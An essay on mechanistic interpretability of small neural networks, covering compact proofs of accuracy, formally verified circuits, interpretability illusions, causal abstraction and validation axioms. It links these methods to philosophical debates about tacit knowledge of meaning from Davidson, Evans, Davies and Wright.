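The trick for adding up parts shows how much a bound can depend on the way it is calculated. Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the right answer's margin over the others. When the largest number is 20, the first part contributes 10 and the second between −9 and −7. When it is 50, the first contributes 0 and the second between 1 and 3, so the margin is always at least 1. But a program that takes the worst case of each part separately adds 0 to −9 and gets −9, although those two values never occur together. The program does better if it first splits the second part into an average for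 each largest number (−8 and 2) and a remainder between −1 and 1. The first part plus the average is 2 in both cases, and adding the worst remainder gives the correct bound of 1. In the experiment, this trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

A sample is better than any of the short proofs for finding out how accurate the network is. A network that is 99.92% accurate makes about eight errors in 10,000 trials, which supports a minimum accuracy of about 99.86% with 95% confidence. The proofs give certainty instead, and they also measure how complete and precise the explanation is. Among proofs that simplified the head's comparisons to a single direction, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose real comparisons were closer to that simplification. The gap between 70.2% and 99.92% therefore reflects what the explanation leaves out or states too roughly,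 not errors by the network.

### Why small errors ruin long proofs

The strength of attention between two numbers comes from multiplying four tables of weights. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a much simpler table with little error. When they instead simplified each of the four tables before multiplying, their proof had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

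"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" calls the problem "compounding structureless errors". Suppose there are 100 errors of size 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But someone who can't explain the signs has to allow for a total of 1, in case they are all the same. With several layers, each layer's errors pass through the next, and the allowance can quickly exceed any margin the network has.

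Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could have a short and nearly perfect account, but no short proof that it is nearly perfect. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens, which would give up some of the certainty that a proof provides and testing on samples does not.

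### Networks with layers of neurons

The networks in that experiment had no layer of neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a layer in networks that add modulo 59. The attention heads in these networks always give the two numbers equal weight, so they can't multiply waves together as the heads in Nanda and colleagues' network do. They can only average the two numbers' points on each circle. If the points lie at the angles *A* and *B*, their average lies in the direction of (*A* + *B*)/2 or directly opposite, and the neurons have to double that angle to get *A* + *B*.

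Yip and colleagues found that the neurons do this by estimating an area, much as one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Write *s* for (*A* + *B*)/2, *C* for the angle of a possible answer, and [*x*]₊ for *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The layer approximates the integral

∫ [cos(*s* + φ)]₊ cos(*C* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*A* + *B* − *C*),

where φ runs over a full turn. Each neuron has its own value of φ and supplies one rectangle. The right-hand side is largest when *C* equals *A* + *B*, which makes the right answer score highest.

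The network's actual error in this approximation is 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. Without running the network on every pair, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Their proof assumes that the curve always has its maximum slope between neighbouring neurons, which overestimates the error nearly everywhere. A bound below 100% still shows that the integral captures something about the layer, but it covers only this step and doesn't guarantee the network's accuracy. Of 151 networks they trained in the same way, 100 matched the explanation closely enough for them to carry out the calculation.

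The explanation is also incomplete in a way that affects the scores. If *A* and *B* lie half a turn apart, their average is zero, so that frequency should contribute nothing. Scores calculated with this weakness explain 86% of the variance in the network's real scores, while scores calculated without it explain 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, smaller wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which helps in exactly the cases where the main wave fails.

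Researchers have since used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learn group operations. But these networks are also small, and in 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi still described informative proofs for much larger networks as an open problem.

### Circuits that provably agree with the network

Another way to obtain guarantees is to prove less about more complicated networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits in image classifiers. They run a circuit on its own by replacing all activations outside it with constants, such as zero. Researchers usually check that the circuit and the whole network give similar outputs on a sample of images. Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit's score for the correct class to stay within a tolerance δ of the network's throughout a continuous region. This region contains every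 version of the chosen images in which no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε.

No sample can cover infinitely many images, so they use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier searches for an image in the region on which the two scores differ by more than δ. If it proves that no such image exists, the circuit's score is guaranteed to stay within δ of the full network's throughout the region. They find circuits by starting with the full network and trying to remove its parts one by one, keeping each removal that preserves the required agreement.

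They tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs, and on one that estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from images of a runway. The digit network has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network has 72 filters, the traffic sign network has 48 and the taxiing network has 8. A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same small pattern all over the image. Each circuit was for a batch of three images.

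| Images | ε | δ | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Sampled circuits that agree across the region | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Objects | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

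All the circuits that came with a proof agree with the network across the region, by construction, but most of those that passed a check on only the three images do not, even though changes of this size are almost invisible. The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier reached no answer in time. Finding a circuit from samples took less than a second on average. Finding one with a proof takes considerably longer, but the resulting circuits are only slightly larger.

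The circuits grow much more when the region is enlarged. For the digits at ε = 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held throughout the region, and the proved circuits averaged nearly 29 neurons, which is most of the network. So a circuit can be small partly because it only has to hold over a small region.

Matching the network on one score also doesn't guarantee that a circuit gives the same answer. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the digit circuits to keep the correct class ahead of the next-highest-scoring class by at least half the original margin, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

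### Replaced parts and smallest circuits

Setting the removed parts to zero is arbitrary, because their activations may never all be zero when the network runs. Hadad and colleagues therefore also define robustness under patching, which requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance when the removed parts take any activations that an image in the region could produce. For the digits, 58% of the circuits found by setting the removed parts to zero passed this test, as did 56% of those found by setting them to their average activations. The circuits they built to pass it had 17 neurons on average, compared with 20 and 19 for the other two kinds. For the object photographs, even the proved circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, at a much stricter tolerance of 0.1.

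Researchers generally prefer small circuits, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. It has six parts: one computes *x*₂, two compute *x*₁, two compute whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, and one always gives 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts give 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always *x*₂. Four circuits give the same output:

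- The five parts other than the constant one are quasi-minimal, because the circuit contains at least one part that it cannot lose.
- The part for *x*₂ with both parts for *x*₁ is locally minimal. Removing any one of the three changes the output, but removing both parts for *x*₁ does not.
- One part for *x*₁ with one part for the difference is subset-minimal, because no smaller selection from these two works.
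- The part for *x*₂ alone is cardinally minimal, because no circuit has fewer parts.

Removing parts one by one can stop at a circuit that can't lose any single part but could lose several together. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, the result is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller selection of its parts works. They also describe conditions under which requiring both kinds of robustness ensures this. To estimate how much larger such a circuit is than the smallest working one, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every working circuit needs at least one. The size of the smallest selection that includes a part from every blocking set found so far is a lower bound on the size of any working circuit. In tests on single images of digits, some circuits matched this bound, so no smaller ones existed.

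A circuit of this kind is a smaller network, so someone still has to say what it computes before we have an account. The guarantee also covers only slightly altered versions of three images, not handwritten digits in general. Within that region, though, it rules out the possibility that the agreement is an accident of which images were tested.

### Accounts that are true only where someone tested them

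Davidson's theory allowed the same kind of accident, because adding the clause "and the earth moves" left every derived statement about Marie true. The philosopher John Foster and other critics raised this objection in 1976, and Davidson replied that the statements must hold as laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the difference between a law and an accidental truth with two standard examples from the philosophy of science. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law and applies to gases that nobody has heated. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true, but only by coincidence, so it gives no reason to expect that a new member would be bald.

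Researchers can test whether an account of a network is lawlike by giving the network inputs that nobody has tried before, whereas an interpreter can't stop the earth to see whether Marie would still be asleep.

Two accounts of a network can agree on every input tested and still differ on others. Suppose a network reads an unfinished string of brackets and has to choose the right type of closing bracket. On one account, it closes the most recent opening bracket that is still open. On the other, it checks whether the current nesting depth is odd or even, finds the most recent opening bracket at a depth that is also odd or even, even if that bracket has already been closed, and closes that type. The accounts always agree on strings nested at most two deep, because there is only one odd depth and one even depth, so no sample of these strings, however large, could separate them. After "([{}]",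 the first account correctly gives ")", but the second gives "}", because the current depth is one and the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is "{", at depth three.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found failures of this kind in two-layer transformers trained on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses it to find the bracket that needs closing. The researchers replaced the second layer's attention with simpler versions, a common step in interpreting networks, and compared the simplified network with the original.

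In one version, Friedman and colleagues kept only the few directions in which the attention head's activations vary most. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On strings with new patterns, the simplified network often went wrong, while the original was still almost perfect. These strings were nested no deeper than the training strings, so an account of "strings nested up to ten deep" would have to cover them. Replacing activations with the centre of the nearest cluster had a similar effect. The researchers think these simplifications preserve coarse features, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but lose finer ones that the network needs for less familiar strings.

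A simplification can also make a network look more accurate than it is. In a third version, the head drew only on the position with the highest attention. This version agreed closely with the original on new patterns, in both short and long strings. On strings with deeper nesting, the original was right only about 75% of the time and the simplified network did slightly better, so using it to predict the original's mistakes would have missed some. An account can therefore match the network closely on one new kind of input and less closely on another.

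The same researchers trained four-layer networks to predict the next character of Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying a head changed more predictions in the unfamiliar languages, especially when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. With one head simplified, predictions for repeated names matched the original network's 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in another language. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because other clues in real code help to identify the right bracket. The networks were small and the researchers simplified one head at a time, so the size of the effect in large language models is uncertain.

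The network can also be at fault, when it has learned a shortcut that works on the usual test questions. *Position* (2026) cites networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They did well on standard tests but relied on syntactic patterns that failed on specially constructed examples. The account "it outputs yes if and only if the second sentence follows from the first" would have looked nearly correct on the standard tests. *Position* argues that a claim about a network's internals should predict when the network will succeed or fail on new kinds of input, and which interventions would change the result.

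Including every relevant kind of input when fitting the simplification may not prevent accidental agreement. Friedman and colleagues expect it to help in some cases, such as including deeper strings when forming the clusters. But a feature can matter a great deal for rare inputs and still account for little of the variation in a network's activations, so a method that keeps only the largest sources of variation may discard it even if the data include those inputs.

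## Deciding whether the account must follow the network's inner structure

Three accounts of the network that adds modulo 113 give the same output for all 12,769 possible pairs of numbers: the table of answers, the one-line rule, and the axioms N1 to N4. Testing the network's outputs therefore can't distinguish between them. The table's length counts against it, but the one-line rule would describe the outputs of a network that had memorised every answer just as briefly. To find out whether a network adds or looks up its answers, researchers have to examine its internal states. That leaves open whether an account of the network's outputs should depend on what they find.

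Philosophers of language met the same problem with grammars. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes an example from Quine in which two systems of English grammar allow exactly the same sentences. Some Danish boys learn English by one system and the rest by the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. We can tell which system guides a boy because we know which one he was taught. Native speakers never studied a system of rules, so Quine doubted that anyone could say which of several equivalent systems guides them.

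### Two theories of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, based on the language of ten names and ten verbs. He compared a list of the truth conditions of its 100 sentences with a theory that has 21 axioms, one for each word and one for combining a name with a verb. Only the theory with 21 axioms leads us to expect that speakers who learn or forget a word will gain or lose all the sentences containing it together.

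Evans did not mean that speakers believe the axioms. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains why with an example about poison. Someone who believes a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from her family, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. A rat that once fell ill from the substance just avoids it, so saying the rat believes it is poisonous adds nothing. The axiom for "Asa" is like the rat's case, because a speaker can use it only to understand sentences that contain "Asa".

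Evans called the speaker's relation to the axioms tacit knowledge and defined it as a disposition. A speaker tacitly knows that "Asa" refers to Asa if and only if she has this disposition: for any verb whose axiom she tacitly knows, when she hears "Asa" followed by that verb, she judges the sentence to be true iff the verb applies to Asa. The definition for "runs" is the same with names and verbs exchanged.

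So far the theory of words describes only judgements about whole sentences, and the list describes those equally well. Evans therefore required each disposition to be a real state of the speaker that causes her judgements. The theory of words implies 20 such states, while the list implies 100 separate ones. Each sentence draws on two of the 20, and each of the 20 helps to explain the speaker's response to ten sentences. Patterns of learning and loss are evidence about which of these structures a speaker has.

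### The mirror constraint

In 1987, Martin Davies made this a general requirement, the mirror constraint. If a theory derives the truth conditions of several sentences from one axiom, a single state of the speaker should help cause her to understand them all.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes how Davies also used the constraint to compare theories that differ much less. A third theory of the 100 sentences has no separate axiom for combining words, because the axiom for each verb gives the conditions under which a name followed by that verb is true, as A2 did for "runs". This theory has 20 axioms instead of 21, which explains the subtitle of Davies's paper, "can a 5% difference matter?" Loss doesn't distinguish the two theories, because forgetting a verb means losing ten sentences on either of them.

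Davies then considered how speakers would revise what they know if they learned that a verb placed after a name now describes the past, so that "Asa runs" means that Asa ran. If they had a single state for combining words, they could change it once and understand all 100 sentences correctly. If each verb's state contained its own rule of combination, they would have to change ten states, and someone might get "runs" right while still misunderstanding "walks".

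Revision also helps with an awkward case that Davies invented. A speaker's knowledge is just a list of 100 truth conditions, which she keeps in memory cells arranged in ten rows and ten columns. Two kinds of nutrient feed the cells, so when a supply fails, she forgets every sentence with a certain name or every sentence with a certain verb. Her losses follow the words although she has no knowledge of words. Davies argues that this happens because the nutrient supply isn't sensitive to the information in the cells. A failure can erase ten truth conditions together, but if she learns that "Asa" refers to somebody else, she must still correct ten cells one at a time.

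*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this closes the gap, because someone might construct a similar case for revision, perhaps with a mechanism that blindly copied every correction along its row. To exclude such a mechanism, Davies would need an account of what makes a causal process sensitive to information, which he had not fully worked out.

### Wright's objections

Wright agrees that facts about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he does not think they favour a theory about what words mean. Suppose one state does take part in a speaker's understanding of every sentence containing "Asa". Someone who prefers the list can add that claim to it, along with similar claims for the other 19 words. The enlarged list describes the causal structure completely without mentioning what any word refers to, so the evidence may show only that speakers respond to the forms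 of words. Alexander Miller replied that a theory is a theory of meaning if the standards it must meet ensure that it yields meanings, whatever its axioms mention.

Another objection is that Evans's theory of words has 21 axioms, but he described only 20 states. Speakers with the right dispositions for names and verbs already respond correctly to combinations of them, so no state is left for the axiom of combination to describe. Yet without that axiom the theory yields no truth conditions. Twenty states would suit the third theory better, since its axioms for verbs contain the rule of combination.

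Evans's definitions are also circular, because the one for names mentions verbs and the one for verbs mentions names. Wright grants that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding a word, but he wanted an independent specification of when a disposition will show itself. The circularity is less of a problem for networks, because researchers can identify a state by its location and activations before they know what it contributes.

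Wright suggests an alternative, which is to treat a theory of meaning like a program we might write to explain how homing pigeons find their way. The program would turn whatever a pigeon can sense into a direction to fly, and we would then work out how the bird's nervous system carries it out. The pigeon need not believe anything in the program or have a separate state for each of its lines. Defenders of the mirror constraint reply that this proposal presupposes the constraint. Many programs would bring a pigeon home, and it is hard to see what could make one of them the program the pigeon uses except a match with the causal steps in its nervous system.

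I think the defenders are right about that, but Wright's point about separate lines matters for networks.

The coordinates in N2, for example, are spread over hundreds of neurons, so a match must let one step of an account correspond to many parts of the network.

### Choosing a structure without labelling the parts

Wright's enlarged list, which he meant as an objection, suggests a middle position for networks. The axioms of an account can be about tokens only, as N1 is, so that no neuron is given a meaning. Evidence from inside the network then helps decide whether the account should have an axiom for each token or an entry for each pair. The only claim about the network's internals is that all outputs whose derivations use the axiom for "7" depend on a shared state.

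In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) defends a similar view. Budding applies Davies's (1990) account, on which a network can tacitly know a rule only if its responses to the inputs that fall under the rule have a common cause inside the network, which Davies calls a causal common factor. A network that has memorised its answers instead has a separate process for each input. Like Davies, Budding allows common factors that have no meaning of their own.

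Davies himself denied that networks with distributed activations could qualify. He argued that the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so a common factor has no constant pattern to respond to. Budding answers that similar patterns are enough. A typical transformer also starts with the same embedding for the token "coffee" in every sentence, and later layers mix in information from the context.

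Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in an early language model. After an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model produced text about passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Edits generally carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated answers unchanged, which we would not expect if the model had memorised each sentence separately. A follow-up in 2023 found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well. The experiments therefore support a shared cause behind related answers, which is what matters for the middle position, more strongly than they support any claim about where that cause is.

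### Damaging one state at a time

Evans had to wait for injuries and lapses of memory, whereas researchers can damage a network whenever they like and then restore it. Suppose a network takes one of ten first symbols and one of ten second symbols, and gets all 100 inputs right. The test could go as follows:

1. Choose an internal state, such as a group of neurons, and fix it at its average value.
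2. Run all 100 inputs and mark the failures on a grid, with a row for each first symbol and a column for each second symbol.
3. Restore the state and repeat with another.

Failures that fill whole rows or columns favour an account with an axiom for each symbol, and scattered failures favour a list. Ten failures placed at random on the grid would exactly fill a row or column about once in 870 billion tries, so luck is a very unlikely explanation even after thousands of trials.

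Other shapes can be informative too. When the symbols are the last digits of two numbers being added, the pairs that require a carry form a triangle of 45 cells. If damaging one state caused errors in only those cells, the account should probably include a step for the carry, which depends on both digits.

The problem in Davies's nutrient case is a real risk here. Damaging the embedding of "7" spoils every input that contains "7", even if the rest of the network looks up each pair in a memorised table. These clusters of failures show only that the network reads its input one token at a time. To learn how it combines tokens, researchers have to damage states in which the attention heads have already brought the tokens together.

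Damaging a part of the network can also mislead researchers when another part performs the same function, or when the fixed average that replaces the part's state never occurs in normal use. They can avoid the second problem by replacing the state with one that the network produces on another input. This also resembles Davies's move from loss to revision, because researchers can predict the new output and not just a failure.

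### Swapping states between two inputs

Causal abstraction develops this idea into a general test. Researchers write the account as an algorithm with named variables and choose an alignment, which pairs each variable with a set of activations. They then change those activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. When the new activations come from another input, the change is called an interchange intervention.

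Suppose a network adds three digits *a*, *b* and *c*, and the proposed algorithm has two steps:

*s* = *a* + *b*

output = *s* + *c*

The researchers align *s* with a group of activations in a middle layer. They take 2, 3, 4 as the base input and 6, 1, 9 as the source input.

1. They run the network on the source and record the aligned activations. In the algorithm, *s* is now 7.
2. They run the network on the base, where *s* would be 5 and the output 9.
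3. During this run they replace the aligned activations with the recorded ones and let the later layers continue.
4. The algorithm predicts 7 + 4 = 11, because *s* comes from the source and *c* from the base.

The output also gives a clue about what went wrong if the prediction fails. If the later layers simply add whatever they receive, the possibilities are:

| What the swapped activations carry | Output |
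|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |
| Only *a* | 13 |
| Only *b* | 7 |
| Only *c* | 14 |
| *a* and *b* | 11 |
| *a* and *c* | 18 |
| *b* and *c* | 12 |
| All three | 16 |

A single swap can succeed by luck, so researchers test many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree on 1,840 of 2,000 swaps, the accuracy is 92%.

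A score has to be compared with what an irrelevant state would score. If the activations have no effect, the network still matches the algorithm whenever *a* + *b* is the same in both inputs, which is 6.7% of pairs when all digits are equally likely. If the network outputs only whether the total exceeds 13, an irrelevant state scores 61%. A score of 65% would therefore be strong evidence of some effect in the first task but very little evidence in the second.

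An output of 11 also doesn't show that the network has already added *a* and *b*. On every swap, activations that carry 6 and 1 separately give the same result as activations that carry 7. A researcher could therefore align *s* with the embeddings of the first two digits and score 100%, even though the network hasn't computed anything yet. To support the claim that the sum has been computed in those activations, the researcher should also check that they are nearly the same for 6 and 1 as for 3 and 4. More generally, a high score is weaker evidence when researchers have more freedom in choosing the alignment.

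A Davidsonian can treat the alignment between a group of neurons' activations and *s* = 7 as Davidson treated reference, as a construct justified by yielding the right outputs. The evidence now includes outputs after swaps as well as ordinary ones. No neuron in the group needs its own label, and there is no further question of whether the group "really" means seven. The middle position can therefore use the alignment, even though it looks like giving the activations a meaning, which that position was supposed to avoid.

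Swaps can test only accounts that have intermediate steps. The rule "output *a* + *b* + *c*" has none, so it predicts nothing about the network's inner states, and no swap can count against it.

### The agreement condition

Gauderis and colleagues would not accept such a rule as a full explanation, however well it predicts. They distinguish a network's diagram, which shows its parts and connections, from the functions that those parts compute. An explanation can start from either, and they require the two to agree:

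*I*ₛ = *I*꜀ ∘ ⟦·⟧

For any part of the diagram, *I*ₛ gives the explanation assigned to that part, ⟦·⟧ gives the function it computes, and *I*꜀ gives an explanation based on how that function behaves. The symbol ∘ means applying ⟦·⟧ first and then *I*꜀. Suppose the diagram of an adding network has a part with the explanation "gives 1 iff the final digits add up to at least ten". If the part's function actually gives 1 whenever the second digit is at least five, the two explanations don't match and the interpretation fails. For larger pieces and the whole network, the explanation assembled from the parts must also match the one based on behaviour.

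Gauderis and colleagues point out that agreement is easy to achieve with empty explanations, since "a mathematical function" is true of every part. They therefore also require that someone be able to reconstruct each explained part's function from its explanation, to within a chosen tolerance. The parts need not be single neurons or layers, because a useful unit of computation may span several layers. Their requirement is still stricter than the middle position, because every part that the interpretation covers needs its own explanation.

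They argue that a network's behaviour shows what it does but not how. For example, an account based on outputs would have given no sign that Nanda and colleagues' network was replacing memorised answers with the trigonometric algorithm, or that its test results were about to improve.

A Davidsonian can accept all of this and still say that what a network computes is a separate question. Nanda and colleagues' five networks use different frequencies, but all of them add modulo 113. If an account of what they compute had to include the frequencies, we could no longer say that they compute the same thing. According to the encyclopedia article on knowledge of language, Davidson himself was not interested in whether speakers know the axioms of his theory. Gauderis and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They borrow Robert Kowalski's division of an algorithm into logic, which determines its meaning,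 and control, which affects only how it runs, and they compare a network's input-output behaviour to logic and its division into parts to control. On that comparison, an account of the outputs already covers the logic.

The Davidsonian reply is convincing when researchers have checked every input in the domain, as they can for 12,769 pairs. In a larger domain, what the network computes includes its outputs on untested inputs, and its internal steps are evidence about those outputs. A Davidsonian then has a good reason to look inside the network, but can use the findings as evidence about whether an account meets the output condition, without also requiring the account to match the network's structure.

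### Which uses need a structural match

A shop that uses the network without carries wants to know which totals to check by hand. An account that meets the output condition is enough for that, whatever happens in the middle layers. It is also enough for deciding whether one network can replace another on the same inputs, or for choosing extra training examples where the network goes wrong.

Changing the network directly, however, requires an account that follows its inner structure. To add the missing carry by editing weights, an engineer has to know which activations hold the final digits and where the network combines the tens digits. Predicting what happens after someone removes a part of the network or one of its frequencies also requires such an account.

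Short proofs of accuracy also need an account that at least approximately matches the network's inner structure, because a mistaken account can make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful.

For unfamiliar inputs, whether the account must follow the network's inner structure depends on what researchers can test. Budding describes a classifier that might tell cats from dogs by their ears or by their pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule the classifier uses, without an examination of its inner structure. Similarly, the two rules for closing brackets give different outputs on a string nested three deep. But if researchers cannot identify or produce such an input, the network's ordinary outputs fit both rules. Swapping the network's internal state for ears between two ordinary pictures could then show which rule it uses.

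## Testing an account one step at a time: a network that judges logical formulas

Swapping states between inputs shows whether a network has a variable like the one in an account, but not how many of the account's steps must be right, or how accurate they must be. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) proposed a precise notion of a valid interpretation, though *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* still said in 2026 that the field had none. The 2024 paper's four axioms specify how closely an account must follow a network, both at each step and over the whole chain of steps. The 2025 paper *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* is the later version of this work.

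### Running a program on signs

The axioms borrow from abstract interpretation, a method for proving that software has some desired property. Suppose we want to know whether a program can divide by zero. We can't run it on every number, but we can work out the sign of each result from the signs of the inputs. A positive number times a negative one is negative. A positive number plus a negative one could have any sign, so the analysis returns "unknown".

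Program analysts call such a rule for signs an abstract transformer, a term unrelated to transformer networks. Patrick and Radhia Cousot showed in 1977 that, under reasonable conditions, every operation has a most precise abstract version, according to *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers* (2021). The rule just given is the most precise one for multiplication and signs.

An account of a network resembles the program on signs: it replaces long lists of activations with a few symbols and has its own rule for each step. One large difference is that a program analyst wants a guarantee for every run and accepts "unknown" as an answer to get it, whereas Palumbo and colleagues allow an account to give a definite answer that is wrong on a small share of inputs.

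### The four axioms

Divide the network into steps, such as layers or parts of layers. On a given input, let *u*ᵢ be the activations after step *i*. The account has a matching sequence of rules *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and *s*ᵢ is its result after step *i* on the same input. Two maps translate between the network and the account:

- The abstraction map αᵢ turns the activations after step *i* into symbols of the account.
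- The concretization map γᵢ turns those symbols back into activations.

α usually translates many different activations into the same symbol, so it sorts the network's states into groups, and γ picks one representative of each group. Let *r*ᵢ be the rest of the network after step *i*, so that *r*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ) is the network's normal output. Each axiom requires an equation to hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs in the domain.

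| | The chain up to step *i* | Step *i* alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results agree | P1: αᵢ(*u*ᵢ) = *s*ᵢ | P2: αᵢ(*u*ᵢ) = *h*ᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(*u*ᵢ₋₁)) |
| Replacement is harmless | P3: *r*ᵢ(γᵢ(*s*ᵢ)) = *r*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ) | P4: *r*ᵢ(γᵢ(*h*ᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(*u*ᵢ₋₁)))) = *r*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ) |

P1 runs the network and the account from the original input through step *i* and compares their results. P2 starts the account from the network's state just before step *i* and compares only the results of that step. P3 and P4 write the account's result back into the network, run the remaining layers, and require the output to stay the same. The result comes from the account's whole chain of rules in P3 and from a single rule in P4.

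Suppose our account of a network that adds four digits is that it adds them one at a time, in order. For 2, 3, 4 and 1, the account's running totals are 5, 9 and 10. If the network mistakenly gets 6 at the first step but adds correctly afterwards, its states translate into 6, 10 and 11.

- P1 fails after the first step, because 6 is not 5, and after the second, because 10 is not 9.
- P2 fails at the first step but holds at the second, because the account's rule also turns 6 and 4 into 10.
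- P3 fails at the second step. Writing in the account's 9 makes the network output 10 instead of 11.
- P4 holds at the second step. The rule applied to the network's own 6 gives 10, and the network goes on to output 11 as before.

The chain axioms show that the account has gone wrong by the second step, and the single-step axioms show that the error is in the first. In slides on the work, Palumbo and colleagues describe the common idea as interleaving. If an account is valid, one can switch the calculation from the network to the account and back without changing the result.

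Replacing activations can change the output even when the account and the network agree. Suppose the activations after the first step carry the sum 5 and a copy of the first digit, which a later layer uses. The map α may read the 5 and ignore the copy, so P2 holds. But the standard activations that γ supplies for 5 don't contain the copy, so writing them in may change the output. Interchange interventions take activations from another input, so they don't need to construct any. P3 and P4 require more, because γ has to specify which activations represent 5 in this network.

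*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) strengthens causal abstraction in a related way, by mapping each mechanism of the simpler model to a part of the detailed one. An account then fails if its variables match the network's overall but its steps have no counterparts in the network.

### How small errors add up

If P2 holds at every step for some input, P1 holds too. The account and the network start from the same input, so their first results agree. The account's second rule then works on the same symbols that α reads off the network, so the second results agree, and so on along the chain. P1 can therefore fail at step *i* only on inputs where P2 fails at one of the first *i* steps. Each of those failures affects at most a share ε of the inputs, which gives

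share of inputs where P1 fails at step *i* ≤ *i*ε.

The same bound holds for replacement. If P1 holds at step *i* − 1, P3 and P4 write the same activations into the network at step *i*. So P3 can fail at step *i* only if P1 fails at step *i* − 1 or P4 fails at step *i*. The shares of these failures sum to at most (*i* − 1)ε + ε = *i*ε.

If each step is wrong on 1% of inputs, a three-step account is wrong about the network on at most 3% of inputs. The bound rises to 30% for 30 steps and to 100% for 100 steps, where it no longer guarantees anything. The real figure may be lower, because several steps can fail on the same input. If the failures are independent and no later step cancels them, the account is wrong on 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, of inputs after 30 steps and on 63% after 100. But the error can also reach the bound. If each of 30 steps fails on a different one of 100 inputs, the account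 can be wrong on 30 of them.

The error grows much less when we infer from the whole chain to a single step. If P1 holds both before and after a step, P2 must hold at that step, so an error of at most ε along the chain means an error of at most 2ε at any single step. Researchers who can test the whole chain therefore also learn a good deal about its steps, but they can't learn much about a long chain from testing single steps alone.

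Errors add up similarly when researchers simplify a model in stages, each producing a coarser version than the last. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each stage, provided that the interventions used at the different levels are compatible.

### A network that recognises satisfiable formulas

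Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a network they had trained on a problem from logic called 2-SAT. A formula in this problem is a list of clauses, and each clause joins two literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. For example:

(*p* or *q*) and (not *p* or *q*) and (not *q* or *r*)

The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. The first two clauses can both be true only if *q* is true, and then the third requires *r* to be true. Setting *q* and *r* to true satisfies the formula, whatever the value of *p*. If we add the clause "not *q* or not *r*", no assignment works, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

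The network is a two-layer transformer that reads formulas with ten clauses and five variables and outputs whether they are satisfiable, with 99.76% accuracy. Five variables give ten literals and 100 ordered pairs of literals, so ten clauses can be written in up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ ways. There are too many to test them all, so the error figures for the account are upper confidence bounds from samples.

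The network solves 2-SAT by in effect trying the 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments of its five variables, which Palumbo and colleagues call "approximate brute-force evaluation" in their slides. This is cruder than the fast method, which reads "*p* or *q*" as "if *p* is false, *q* is true", follows chains of such implications, and checks whether any variable both implies its own negation and is implied by it. The network's first layer parses the input, bringing together the two literals of each clause. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to whether the formula is true under particular assignments, and the last step turns their activity into an output.

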